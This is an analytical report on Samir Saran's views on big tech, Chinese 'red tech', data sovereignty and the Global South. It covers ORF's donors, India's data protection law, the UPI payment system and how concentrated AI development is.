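# Samir Saran on digital colonialism, data sovereignty and the Global South

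## Who Samir Saran is and what the dispute over data is about

Samir Saran is an Indian policy analyst and the president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. He argues that a few American and Chinese technology firms hold too much power over other countries, and that developing countries should set their own terms for data and share in the money made from it. When someone in Lucknow or Lagos pays a bill or watches a video by phone, a record of it often ends up with a foreign company. Since the late 2010s, governments and companies have disputed who may decide what happens to such records and who makes money from them.

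Saran trained as an electrical engineer and later took a master's degree in media studies at the London School of Economics. Before joining ORF, he worked for Reliance Industries, India's largest conglomerate, in businesses ranging from petrochemicals to telecoms, retail and media, according to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's *Samir Saran* profile. He sat on that commission, an international group that proposed rules of conduct for states and companies online. He founded CyFy, an annual Indian conference on cybersecurity and internet governance, and he curates the Raisina Dialogue, India's main yearly conference on geopolitics. He also heads the separate foundation that organises Raisina, according to the World Economic Forum's *Samir Saran* page.

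His books, most of them co-written, follow the same interests. The ORF Middle East's *Samir Saran* biography lists *Pax Sinica*, a book about China written with Akhil Deo, and *The New World Disorder and the Indian Imperative*, written with the politician Shashi Tharoor. *GeoTechnoGraphy* (2025), written with Anirban Sarma, is the closest to the subject of this report. It is about how digital technology changes political power and identity.

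### Who pays for ORF

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) publishes its donors every quarter, and Reliance Industries is by far the largest Indian one. It lists a core or general grant from Reliance in 35 of the 36 quarters from April 2016 to March 2025. These grants and one payment from an affiliate, Reliance Ventures, total about 1.6 billion rupees. In the last twelve months of that period, Reliance gave 225 million rupees (roughly $2.7 million), which was about 61% of the domestic contributions ORF declared and about two-fifths of its domestic and foreign contributions combined.

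American technology firms also give to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), but much less than Reliance. Facebook, Google and Microsoft together paid about 16.7 million rupees in the same twelve months. Facebook gave 16.8 million rupees in July to September 2017 and Microsoft gave 16.6 million in December 2023, both less than Reliance's smallest quarterly grant. No other technology firm gave as much in a quarter. In its domestic list, ORF records the technology firms' money as project funding and Reliance's as funding for the whole institution. Apple, Qualcomm, Uber and Twitter are also listed as donors. Huawei, the only Chinese technology company in either list, gave one million rupees in late 2016. ORF's foreign list runs to March 2026, and the most recent payment in it from a technology firm is 4.3 million rupees from Google in May 2025. The larger foreign sums of recent years came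 mostly from foundations and governments, above all the Gates Foundation.

Saran also has a personal link to Microsoft through its Digital Peace Now initiative. In *‘Digital Peace Now’ launches this weekend* (2018), Microsoft announced this public campaign against governments' use of the internet as a weapon, with the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) as a founding member of the advisory board. As of April 2025, ORF's *Samir Saran* biography listed him as a member of the initiative's board. The newer ORF Middle East biography doesn't mention the seat, so he may no longer hold it.

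ORF has donors with opposing interests. Reliance's chairman has campaigned for Indian control of Indian data, and the American donors include firms that such control would restrict. None of this is evidence of why Saran holds his views.

### Sovereignty, localisation and "colonialism"

*Data sovereignty* is the claim that a state may decide how data about its people and territory is stored, used and shared. *Data localisation* is a narrower legal requirement that some data be stored or processed inside the country. People often confuse the two, but a government can claim full sovereignty over data and still let nearly all of it leave, provided it keeps the power to stop the flow. Localisation does not by itself determine who profits from the data, since a server in Mumbai may belong to a company in Seattle.

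*Digital colonialism* is the charge that foreign firms take data from poorer countries and keep most of the profit and control, as colonial powers did with raw materials. The sociologist Michael Kwet did much to bring the phrase into academic use with a 2019 article in the journal *Race & Class*, which used South Africa as its case. He criticized American power in the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific. He argued that this power came from owning the software, hardware and networks, so data was only part of his concern.

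Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, two media scholars, prefer the term "data colonialism", by which they mean something broader. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a Harvard internet research institute, quotes their definition of it as "an emerging social order, specifically for the appropriation of human life", by means of digital data. On that view, a user in Ohio is also a source of raw material, and the division between exploiter and exploited does not simply follow the one between rich and poor countries. Couldry and Mejias (2022) traced research that preceded their concept or developed alongside it, some of which they had found only after publishing their book on the subject.

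Trade lawyers and officials adopted the language of digital colonialism for more practical ends. In ITPro's *Is big tech the new East India Company?*, Abhijit Das, then head of the Centre for WTO Studies at the Indian Institute of Foreign Trade, called trade agreements the most important legal instrument for making digital colonisation worse. He wanted countries to stay free to restrict data flows and require local storage. His argument is much more specific than the idea of a new social order, and it is the version that bears on Indian policy.

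A country's own government can also face the charge of digital colonialism. Arora and Manohar (2025), writing in an Indian law review, describe the Indian state's real efforts to counter foreign firms, including digital public infrastructure, which means shared systems for identity, payments and records that private companies can build on. But they also argue that the state uses digital tools to strengthen its own control, and so continues colonial patterns. Anyone who moves power over data from a foreign company to a national government has to answer that objection. Sovereignty as defined above belongs to the state, and the people the data describes may or may not benefit from it.

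Saran appears to use neither "digital colonialism" nor "data colonialism", though his position overlaps with that of critics who use those terms. He criticises two camps, which he calls "big tech", the large firms of the American West Coast, and "red tech", Chinese technology that serves the Communist Party.

The best-known of them in India is Mukesh Ambani, the chairman of Reliance Industries. In a speech at an investment summit in Gujarat in January 2019, he urged Prime Minister Narendra Modi to pursue data localisation, as C. Raja Mohan (2019) reported in his column *Raja Mandala*. Ambani called data "the new oil", asked for a national movement "against data colonisation", and said that India's data should be owned and controlled by Indians, "and not by corporates, especially global corporations". Read literally, this would also exclude Reliance from owning and controlling the data.

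Raja Mohan noted that Ambani planned to take on Amazon and Walmart in retail, and compared the speech with what other executives were asking for at the time. Jack Ma of Alibaba wanted fewer barriers to online trade. Tim Cook of Apple, which depended less on personal data than Google or Facebook did, wanted a strict American privacy law. Raja Mohan observed that each proposal would greatly affect its proposer's business. This self-interest is a reason to examine the case for localisation closely, but it counts just as much against the case for open borders.

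### What India has done

In April 2018, before Ambani spoke, the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, ordered companies that handle payments to store payment data only in India. In July a government committee led by B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, proposed a much wider rule in a draft data protection bill. The bill would have required firms to keep at least one copy of personal data on a server in India, and to process "critical" personal data, a category the government would define, only in India.

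An international dispute followed in 2019. In January, Shinzo Abe, then prime minister of Japan, proposed *Data Free Flow with Trust*, the idea that data should cross borders freely where privacy and security are protected. At the G20 summit in Osaka in June, Japan and its partners issued a declaration launching the "Osaka Track", a process based on this idea. The declaration linked the process to talks on electronic commerce that 78 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had joined (Global Affairs Canada, 2019). India, which had stayed out of those talks, did not sign the declaration, and neither did Indonesia or South Africa (Digital Watch, *The G20 Osaka Data Track raises controversy*). The Week (2019) also listed Egypt among the countries that resisted and noted that Modi was absent from the session.

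India's refusal was narrower than many accounts suggest. Project DISCO, a technology industry association's blog, distinguishes the Osaka Track declaration from the summit's main communiqué, which all the G20 leaders issued and which also includes the phrase "data free flow with trust". India accepted the phrase in the communiqué but declined to join a negotiation based on it. Its foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, said that data is a new form of wealth and that talks about it belong in the WTO, as Inc42's *G20 Summit* reported. That reason is in some tension with the Osaka Track's purpose, which was to feed a WTO negotiation, but that negotiation covered only the members who had opted in, and India wanted all members included.

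Palit (2019) thought India's refusal to sign was predictable. Earlier in June, India and South Africa had jointly asked the WTO to end its moratorium on customs duties for electronic transactions, which suggested that India was unlikely to sign up for freer digital trade. China signed in Osaka even though, as Palit also noted, its views on data flows were close to India's.

A year later, on 22 September 2020, India refused explicitly when Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, told G20 trade ministers that it could not accept Data Free Flow with Trust. Inc42's *Can’t Allow Free Flow Of Data Across Countries* reports his reasons. He said that many countries neither understood the concept well nor covered it adequately in their laws, and that developing countries, including India, needed room to finish writing their data rules. He also said that arrangements based on uninhibited flow were "grossly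 inadequate to address our concerns on data access" and could widen the digital divide between countries.

Most of this is an argument for waiting, which weakens once a country has passed its law. The point about access still applies after that. Data may move freely in principle while a handful of firms hold it and Indian companies cannot get it. That summer, an Indian government expert committee had proposed one remedy, compulsory sharing of *non-personal data* (data that does not identify anyone). The food delivery company Swiggy and two American-led business groups objected, some of them because India had no personal data law yet. In the same months, the government banned more than 200 Chinese apps in the name of sovereignty, weeks after a Chinese military incursion in Ladakh. So by late 2020 India was pressing its claim over data against both American and Chinese companies.

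The law took longer and came out milder. A government bill of December 2019 limited the storage requirement to sensitive and critical data, and the government withdrew the bill in August 2022. In The Hindu's *Data opportunity at the G20* (2022), Arindrajit Basu and Karthik Nachiappan observed that India had championed data sovereignty well before richer countries did. They also asked the government to use the four years of the central bank's payments rule to measure whether localisation worked.

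India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act became law on 11 August 2023, according to the Press Information Bureau's explainer. The Act drops the general duty to keep a copy of personal data in India. Companies may send personal data to any country unless the government restricts transfers to it. In *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*, a September 2026 column, Pooja Dhumal calls this deliberately more permissive than European law, which requires companies to show that data will stay protected abroad. The government had not restricted any country by then. Stricter rules still apply in particular sectors, most clearly under the 2018 payments rule.

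Most duties under even this light regime have yet to start. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), published in November 2025, delay them by eighteen months. Rule 15, on transfers abroad, takes effect on 13 May 2027, according to DPDP Wiki's *Rule 15*. It lets firms transfer data if they meet any requirements the government sets about making the data available to foreign states or bodies those states control. An order of October 2026 dealt instead with consent for children and people with disabilities and the duty to audit, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

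Localisation could still return through Rule 13, which also takes effect in May 2027. It applies to "significant data fiduciaries", the companies and other bodies that the government gives extra duties for reasons such as the volume or sensitivity of the data they handle. The government may, on the advice of a committee it appoints, specify personal data that these bodies must not send out of India, along with the traffic data about its movement. The rule doesn't limit which kinds of personal data the government may choose.

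## Saran's case against American and Chinese technology power

Saran's main complaint is about who sets the rules for public life online, not where companies keep records and may send them, which India's data rules govern. He made it most fully in *Big Tech vs. Red Tech* (2022), an essay that grew out of his remarks at the Summit for Democracy, a meeting of governments that the United States convened in December 2021. ORF credits Shashank Mattoo, a former junior fellow, as a contributor.

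### Platforms that escape the law and firms that serve a party

Facebook, Google, Twitter and other American platforms influence what people in a democracy read and think, and Saran believes nobody in history has held comparable power over speech. American governments eventually used domestic law to bring the steel, oil and tobacco industries under control, but Saran argues that this is much harder with companies that operate across borders.

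Saran criticizes the platforms for removing both too much and too little. He faults them for removing Donald Trump and censoring posts against the view of their own ombudsmen, but also for ranking posts by how much reaction they drew, which helped spread hate speech and false claims about Covid-19. His underlying objection is that a company in California makes these decisions, and the voters and courts of the country concerned can do little about them. He also says the companies obstructed regulation "in every instance", from New Delhi to Canberra. The only case he cites is Facebook's brief removal of news pages in Australia, which is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and later in the essay he credits Australia, India and Canada with stricter rules.

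Saran argues that Chinese firms' technology serves the Communist Party. At home, the party uses facial recognition to watch citizens, especially the Uighur minority in Xinjiang. Saran says that Chinese officials and state media have spread disinformation abroad about the origins of Covid-19, and that China has interfered in Taiwan's elections. He also cites Huawei's promotion of "New IP" at the bodies that set technical standards. New IP is a proposed replacement for the basic rules by which computers exchange data on the internet, and industry analysts feared it would give governments much more control over the network.

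Saran blames American firms for escaping political control in the countries where they operate, and Chinese firms for being under the political control of one party. A law that makes platforms answer to Indian courts would deal with much of what he says about Facebook, but it would do little about a supplier that answers to Beijing, where the practical question is whether to buy the equipment at all. He also considers the American side easier to correct, since foreign governments and campaigners can lobby in Washington and Brussels but have no similar option in China. The two problems overlap, because much of the Chinese disinformation he describes circulated on Twitter. He drew the same contrast in a talk for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The institute's abstract for *Technology, Order and Disorder* mentions drawbacks for other nations on both sides.

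In his 2022 essay, Saran presents democracies, rich or poor, as the victims. He discusses Australia, Canada, Sweden, France and Taiwan, but no country in Africa or Latin America.

*Power and Territory in the Digital Age*, a review of Saran's later book in the journal of the Brazilian foreign policy institute CEBRI, questions the line between private American power and state-directed Chinese power. It argues that American technology firms owe their strength to past choices by governments, which funded them and created the conditions for their growth. The American state also acts directly. Participants at a technology summit in New Delhi in April 2025 complained that US export controls were holding back the building of AI infrastructure in India, according to Carnegie India's *GTS Report 2025* (2025). Saran's two categories, platforms that ignore local law and firms that serve the Chinese party,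 don't cover limits on chip exports.

### The four "design flaws"

By 2025 developing countries had become central to the argument. In *GeoTechnoGraphy*, Saran and Anirban Sarma trace much of the conflict over digital technology to four "design flaws", which they set out in an extract the World Economic Forum published as *2 experts on the 'design flaws' in today's era*.

Saran and Sarma first argue that the places that produce technology impose their values on the places that use it. The big social media platforms developed under the First Amendment, which stops the US government from restricting most speech. They say that most cultures want free speech but also set conditions on it, and that a platform built without those conditions has "institutionalized the right to offend" everywhere it operates.

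Another concern is that private firms stand between citizens and their state. Cloud providers, online retailers and social media companies now run services that a country's economy and politics depend on, but the authors think these firms show little regard for local law. They give two examples from India. In 2023 the government accused Twitter of repeatedly breaking national laws and refusing to take down harmful content. In 2024 WhatsApp said it would leave India if the government kept requiring it to break end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message.

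The WhatsApp case is weaker evidence than Saran and Sarma suggest. The company was certainly dictating terms to an elected government, but it did so to keep the police from reading private messages, and they say in the same extract that innovation should not come at the cost of privacy. Many Indian users may have sided with the company. Both examples show a firm resisting the Indian state without establishing that it was acting against Indian citizens.

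The authors then contrast the United States, which leads in digital innovation, with the European Union, which leads in regulation through its AI Act and its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Technology developers therefore court Silicon Valley and Brussels, and principles presented as "universal" or "responsible" come from a small part of the rich world. Saran's view of Europe had become more mixed by this point. In 2022 he called the GDPR an excellent example of political regulation and found the spread of European standards to other countries useful. The 2025 extract still praises the law but also treats Brussels' influence as one of the things marginalising developing countries.

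The last flaw they identify is a "capabilities asymmetry". Some countries skip the earlier stages of a technology and adopt an advanced service before their institutions are ready for it. Thailand temporarily banned motorcycle ride-hailing in 2016 because it lacked a legal framework for services like Uber and Grab. Grab is a Southeast Asian company, so the problem isn't limited to American technology. In June 2021 Nigeria suspended Twitter for seven months after the platform deleted a tweet by President Muhammadu Buhari. The government cited its limited ability to regulate social media.

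The Nigerian case supports the claim about capability quite well, since a state with better tools would have had options between doing nothing and switching the service off. It also shows how a government can use sovereignty over a platform against the public. After an American company removed one post by the president, his government responded by cutting off every Nigerian who used the site. Saran and Sarma acknowledge that the ban disrupted political debate and civic life.

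Reviewers liked the book, and most of their objections were mild. Doszpodné Polgár (2026), in *Navigating the Nexus*, recommended it to students but found that it dwelt on the harms of digital technology and could have explored good practice further. Qadri, in *An 'Unputdownable' Guide to Digital Power*, objected more sharply to its reliance on Samuel Huntington, the political scientist who predicted that future conflicts would follow the lines between civilisations. Qadri called Huntington's original essay largely propagandistic, and thought it dangerous to play down borders in favour of communities that share a way of thinking. The complaint about borders seems unfair, because the book's opening, as CEBRI quotes it, calls the idea of the end of geography "laughable". The complaint about Huntington is stronger, because the argument about exported values depends on each society having a settled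 view of what people may say, and people within India and within Nigeria disagree about that.

### What Saran says about money

Little of Saran's case concerns who earns what. In 2022 he referred to a "digital gold rush" and listed data ownership among the questions each country should debate. In the 2025 extract he and Sarma accuse the companies of "amassing ill-gotten empires of personal data", of making users dependent on them and of trying to crush rivals. They come closest to an economic grievance in one sentence, where they write that countries building up their own technology want recognition as innovators and producers, "not merely as markets for technologies developed elsewhere".

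By Doszpodné Polgár's account, Saran and Sarma explain in their book how a platform with more users collects more data, improves its algorithms and becomes harder to leave. They also observe that the benefits of AI are unequally distributed and that the Global North dominates its use. They mention the idea that AI could establish a new colonial world order, but attribute it to other researchers.

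The economic side of the case is underdeveloped in these texts. Saran and Sarma describe market power and a wish for status as producers, but they don't trace how money moves from a user in India to a company's accounts or estimate how much a developing country loses. The charge of digital colonialism needs that analysis because it is a claim about profit as well as control.

### How data turns into income

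The United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), the UN body for trade and poorer countries' development, supplied the missing mechanism, which its *Digital Economy Report 2021* calls the "data value chain".

The chain begins when an app records what someone buys, watches or searches for. One person's record is worth almost nothing, so a company has to pool it with millions of others and analyse them together, which takes computing power, capital and skilled staff. The result is what UNCTAD calls "digital intelligence", such as a prediction of who will repay a loan. The company builds this into a product and sells it, sometimes to people in the country where the records came from. In Kenya, financial apps, often from American firms, handle payments and insurance for a commission. The firms also use the data to model each customer's risk, and UNCTAD suggests that these models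 may matter as much to the firms' profits as the commissions.

UNCTAD warns that developing countries could become "mere providers of raw data" and then have to pay for the intelligence that others extract from it. Their *value capture*, the share of income from data that stays in the country where the data arose, would then be low. UNCTAD doesn't expect competition to correct this. Collecting and cleaning data costs a lot at the start and very little afterwards, so the biggest firms have the lowest costs. Their products bring in more data, which further improves the products. These firms can also deny others access to their data.

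The comparison with colonial raw materials fails in one respect, because data, unlike copper shipped out of Zambia, can be in two places at once. A copy in Oregon does not stop an Indian company from using the same records. The company lacks access to the data, which was Goyal's complaint to the G20 in 2020, and often lacks the means to process it. This is why UNCTAD finds no evident link between storing data at home and economic development, and considers access to data useless without the capacity to process it. But it concedes that, until countries agree on international rules, keeping data at home may be the only way a government can try to benefit from it.

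UNCTAD's account of who benefits fits Saran's pairing of big tech and red tech better than the word "colonialism". It places the United States and China at the centre and everyone else, including Japan and the European Union, at the periphery, though rich countries are much better prepared to cope. Local ownership would not necessarily change how companies treat users. UNCTAD observes that successful regional platforms, such as Mercado Libre in Latin America and Jumia in Africa, mostly handle data as the large global platforms do, on a smaller scale.

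The size of the loss is unknown because, as UNCTAD points out, there are no official statistics on cross-border data flows. Saran's case therefore rests on an account of how the loss happens and on indirect measures of ownership.

### Amitabh Kant's version

Amitabh Kant has made the economic charge far more bluntly than Saran. Kant was India's chief G20 negotiator and earlier ran NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he said that Indians give OpenAI's ChatGPT "33 per cent more data than the US", as Business Today (2026) reported. He said that American companies refine their models on data from the Global South and will later sell products back to it at a very high cost. He wanted developing countries to build models on their own data.

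The number is doubtful. Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models* (2026) reports Kant's claim differently, as India contributing nearly 33% of the data global companies use to refine their models. Neither outlet gives a source for the figure. World Bank estimates cited in Open Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* put all lower-middle-income countries, including India, at 18.7% of AI use in April 2025, against 58.4% for high-income countries. Use is only a rough guide to data, and it has grown since then, but India's use would have had to grow enormously for the country to supply a third of the data. The other version, that India provides more data than the United States, is easier to believe. But ORF Middle East, a branch of Saran's own institution, describes India as OpenAI's second-largest market, with about 100 million users. If the United States is the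 largest, Indian users would have to use ChatGPT considerably more on average than American users to provide more data.

Kant's claim about price is a forecast, and present evidence on it is mixed. At the same summit Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said that a ChatGPT subscription of about $20 a month was too expensive for many people, and asked for prices that reflect what poorer countries can pay. However, ORF Middle East reports that revenue per user is higher in North America and Europe and will probably stay so for some time. The companies may mainly get data and future business from Indian users, which is consistent with Kant's account but doesn't prove it.

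Others have since used openly colonial language. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian company Sarvam AI, warned in November 2026 that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Sarvam builds Indian models, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, much as Ambani did in 2019. Philip Davis, the prime minister of the Bahamas, who has no such product to sell, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "This is colonisation by data", as IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026) reported.

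### How concentrated the industry is now

Saran and Sarma back their claim of American dominance with figures from 2023 and 2024. American institutions produced 61 significant AI models in 2023, compared with 21 from the European Union and 15 from China. The United States also had 60% of the world's top AI researchers and $249 billion in private funding.

The low figure for China is now the most out of date. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with an *open-weight* model, one that anybody can download and run on their own machines. According to Carnegie India, participants at the April 2025 summit in New Delhi concluded that a developer could build competitive AI with limited resources. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models, so CEBRI's reviewer overstated the case in taking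 DeepSeek as proof that open models could outperform far better-funded closed ones. Even so, a count of models that put China behind Europe gives a misleading picture of who can compete with the United States.

Open-weight models also weaken Saran's economic argument about value capture, more than they weaken his political one. A hospital in Nairobi can run such a model on local or rented computers without sending patients' records to the developer or paying it a subscription, so the developer doesn't collect the data or sell the intelligence back. The hospital still depends on a foreign company to release the next version. And if Saran is right that Chinese technology serves the party, a free Chinese model gives the party an easy way to spread its view of Taiwan or Xinjiang to people who never chose it.

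AI investment remains concentrated in the same two countries. In 2021 UNCTAD calculated that the United States and China had received 94% of funding for AI start-ups over the previous five years. A later report by ICRIER, an Indian economic research institute, and the technology investor Prosus put their share at 80% of venture capital for AI across 32 countries and ranked India sixth in 2024, according to Outlook Business' *India Can't be US, China's Colony*. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the share has fallen.

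Data centres show a wider gap between rich and poor. High-income countries had 73% of them in June 2025, China had 11% and India about 3%, according to World Bank figures in Open Magazine. *From Divide to Delivery*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares India's 3% of capacity with the roughly one-fifth of the world's data it produces. This is probably the most striking figure for the view that India supplies raw material for others to process, though it measures capacity and not ownership or profit.

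AI use is much less concentrated than AI development. ORF Middle East calls deployment the industry's least concentrated layer and lists Indonesia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico and Vietnam among OpenAI's fastest-growing markets. But World Bank figures for the other income groups imply that the poorest countries accounted for less than half a percent of AI use in April 2025, so they hardly even supplied data to these systems.

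Countries outside the United States and China face a less stark choice than Saran's pairing of big tech and red tech implies. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) looked at India and the United Arab Emirates and concluded that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations, but they need not depend on the United States or China.

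## What Saran wants developing countries to do about data

Saran's remedies are milder than his criticism. In his articles and book, he asks for open public data, regulation that voters control, and markets with a few firm rules. He doesn't demand data localisation, a tax on foreign platforms or payment to the countries the data comes from in the texts where he makes these proposals.

### Sharing public data

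Saran and Anirban Sarma wanted governments to open up their separate stores of data and publish more of it, in a form good and recent enough to use. They argued for this in *India will prioritise data for development at G20* (2022), an Observer Research Foundation article that first appeared in the Hindustan Times. India had just taken over the G20 presidency, and Modi had promised to make "data for development" part of it. Saran and Sarma praised a NITI Aayog platform that publishes official datasets with tools for analysing them. They also welcomed a planned scheme to give start-ups and researchers anonymised data to train AI models.

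The article acknowledges that this could conflict with sovereignty, and calls for a "prudent balance" between data sovereignty and a "data commons", a pool of data that could benefit all countries. G20 members would try to agree on which data is sensitive and consider how to share data across borders, under a norm of reciprocity. The article doesn't specify where the balance lies or what a country owes in return for the data it takes.

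If India published detailed drone maps of its farmland and Brazil did the same in return, both agriculture ministries would gain. But an American company could also train a crop-forecasting model on both sets of maps and sell the forecasts to farmers in both countries. It would owe nothing in return, because this kind of reciprocity binds only governments. The company might gain the most, since it already has the computers and staff to process the maps. The proposal also doesn't cover the private records of purchases, searches and messages that Saran accuses the platforms of amassing.

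In an interview for the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the journalist Karen Hao argues that calling countries of the Global South "data rich" reinforces colonial dynamics by making it easier to extract their data, minerals and labour. Saran and Sarma don't use the phrase, but they present India's growing stock of data as something the country can offer the world.

### Rules that democracies make together

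In his 2022 essay, Saran wants technology regulation to be "political" as well as functional, meaning that societies rather than the industry should decide what it is for. He says each country should debate whether to make privacy a fundamental right and who should have access to data. He complains that both "governing elites" and technology companies have kept citizens out of these decisions.

Saran admires the GDPR partly because companies outside the European Union must also follow it when they serve people inside. Data moves freely within the bloc and with protections when it leaves, and countries with a similar view of privacy get easier terms. A government can protect its citizens this way without keeping their data at home. But Europe could impose its rules on foreign companies because they needed its customers. India may have similar leverage, unlike smaller markets such as Costa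 Rica.

Saran wants democracies to act together because the problem crosses borders, and he endorses two existing proposals. One is Robert Fay's Digital Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the large economies. Fay's board would lead talks on regulating AI, misinformation and the process by which companies turn data into income. The other is the D10, which Boris Johnson proposed when he was British prime minister. It would be a group of ten democracies that buy much of their 5G equipment from one another. Saran thought it could also develop common rules for social media and penalise countries that run influence campaigns.

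Governments set up neither body. The D10 would also have done little for the Global South, because Johnson planned to add Australia, India and South Korea to the G7, and India would have been the group's only developing country.

By 2025 Saran's emphasis had moved towards markets. In the extract from their book, Saran and Sarma write that they are "not anti-business, anti-market or even anti-capitalist" and are "not advocates of 'big gov'". They want light regulation that keeps new technologies "non-predatory, non-exclusive and locality-sensitive", and want companies and civil society to help shape it. This is compatible with the 2022 essay, since a rule can come from voters and still be light. It fits less well with the extract's diagnosis that the big companies are too large and fast-moving for many of the usual remedies against monopoly. If those remedies are too weak, light regulation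 probably is too. Their other answer is India's digital public infrastructure, which they credit with "levelling the domestic playing field".

### The Indian model

Saran described this model as two layers on a visit to New Zealand, according to the Asia Media Centre's *Dr Samir Saran* (2025). The lower layer is the "India Stack", publicly owned systems for identity, payments and records that every citizen can use. Private firms compete to sell services in the "lifestyle" layer above it. He also credited rules and targeted subsidies with helping companies serve poor customers at a profit. In his view, Indian politicians built all this because voters would have thrown them out if daily life had not improved.

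He called the model "India's most important export" and said other developing countries increasingly want to learn to build such systems. He argued that India is a credible partner for countries wary of both America and China because it is a large power that seeks no colonies or overseas bases and pushes no ideology abroad.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with Saran and Sarma's argument in the book that technology carries the values of the place that produced it. An identity system designed in India would presumably carry India's values. The risk is smaller where the code is open, because the adopting country can change the software and run it without India's permission.

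Saran's list of achievements includes cheap mobile data, which is due in large part to the price war that Jio started in 2016. Jio is the telecom company of Reliance, a donor to ORF.

### One payment on UPI

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's instant payment system, is the best-known part of the India Stack. Suppose a customer buys vegetables for 200 rupees and scans the stall's QR code with Google Pay. The customer types the amount and a PIN, which the app encrypts so that Google can't read it. A partner bank passes the request to a central switch run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI). NPCI asks the customer's bank to check the PIN and take out 200 rupees, then tells the seller's bank to add the same amount to the seller's account. The payment takes a few seconds, and the banks later settle what they owe one another through the Reserve Bank.

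The common rules, the switch and the final settlement are the public part. They let an approved app reach an account at any participating bank, so a start-up doesn't have to negotiate with hundreds of banks. NPCI is a non-profit company supervised by the Reserve Bank and owned by banks, including private and foreign ones, so "publicly owned" is a loose description.

UPI's open infrastructure let many companies offer payment apps, but two foreign-controlled firms dominate the market. PhonePe, which is mostly owned by Walmart, and Google Pay together handled roughly four-fifths of UPI payments in 2025. NPCI announced in 2020 that no app should handle more than 30%, but it has repeatedly delayed enforcing the limit, and in December 2024 it moved the deadline to the end of 2026.

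The banks and NPCI each have a record of the vegetable purchase, and the app's operator also learns who paid whom, when and how much. The Reserve Bank's 2018 rule keeps the payment data in India, but it doesn't give an Indian competitor access to Google's records. India partly remedies this with *account aggregators*, licensed companies that pass a person's bank records to a lender if that person agrees. A small lender can then see much of the same spending history.

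Hardly anyone earns money from the payment itself. Since 2020, Indian law has barred banks and payment companies from charging merchants for ordinary UPI payments. For 2024–25, the government instead offered the banks and the app a shared subsidy of 0.15% on payments of up to 2,000 rupees to small merchants. On this sale, that comes to 0.3 rupees. A 1% card fee would have cost the seller 2 rupees, so the seller gains more from UPI than the companies do.

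The apps make their money from other sources, such as bill payments, advertising and commissions on loans and insurance. Like the financial apps in Kenya, they use payment histories to help judge borrowers. UPI does well on value capture for the payment itself, because the vegetable seller keeps the saving. But part of the profit the apps make from users' data goes to shareholders abroad.

### Saran on AI in 2025 and 2026

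The Observer Research Foundation lists a commentary by Saran from 24 December 2025, "Beyond Chips, Data Centres Lies India's AI Opportunity". A second appeared in Marathi two days later, titled roughly "The next age belongs to AI: how ready is India?" The English title places India's opportunity outside hardware. This is consistent with his earlier remarks in New Zealand, where he credited India's progress more to its public-private model than to scientific breakthroughs.

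India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the yearly government AI summits held in the Global South. It drew 300,000 people, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. On 19 February, Saran moderated a panel with Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, and ministers from Costa Rica and the United Arab Emirates, as Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026) records. He mostly asked questions, about how AI would spread and what kind of international cooperation would suit small countries. But he told the Costa Rican minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, that their two countries had 1.5 billion people between them, "so we will negotiate together".

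Krishnan said the United States wanted to share its chips and models with its allies, while Bogantes said only four of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean had an AI strategy when Costa Rica began working on one. She wanted governments to start with data governance and the value of data, and to let innovation come before regulation.

Saran's colleagues come closer than he does to alleging digital colonialism. In *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Yadav, Heyes and Sarma (2026) bring together the results of 22 events that ORF held before the summit. They recommend local data protection laws to "curb data extraction from the Global South", with clear rules on consent before anyone uses personal data to train an AI model. Like UNCTAD, they warn about countries that merely supply data. Saran is not an author of the report and may not share its recommendations. The Reliance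 Foundation was a partner in two of the events, both in New York.

The same report advises India to become the place where people use AI on the largest scale, "rather than competing in a frontier model race it need not win". It also describes a proposal from a meeting in Johannesburg for an AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board, as Fay's Digital Stability Board had been.

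### Sovereignty for whom?

Taking power over data away from foreign companies may only hand it to the Indian state and Indian conglomerates. Anja Kovacs and Nayantara Ranganathan of the Internet Democracy Project, an Indian research group, raised this concern in a 2019 paper, *Data Sovereignty, of Whom?* They criticised treating data as a national resource because this obscures how closely data is tied to people's bodies and lives. Arora and Manohar went further, arguing that the Indian state's digital projects continue colonial patterns. In *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, Mishra (2026) wrote that the Delhi summit had exposed contradictions in India's attempt to offer an alternative to the American and Chinese models.

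Indian law gives critics good grounds for this worry. The 2023 data protection Act lets the government exempt its own agencies for reasons that include state security and public order. The government also appoints the members of the board that enforces the Act. Indian citizens may therefore have more protection against companies such as Google than against state agencies such as the police.

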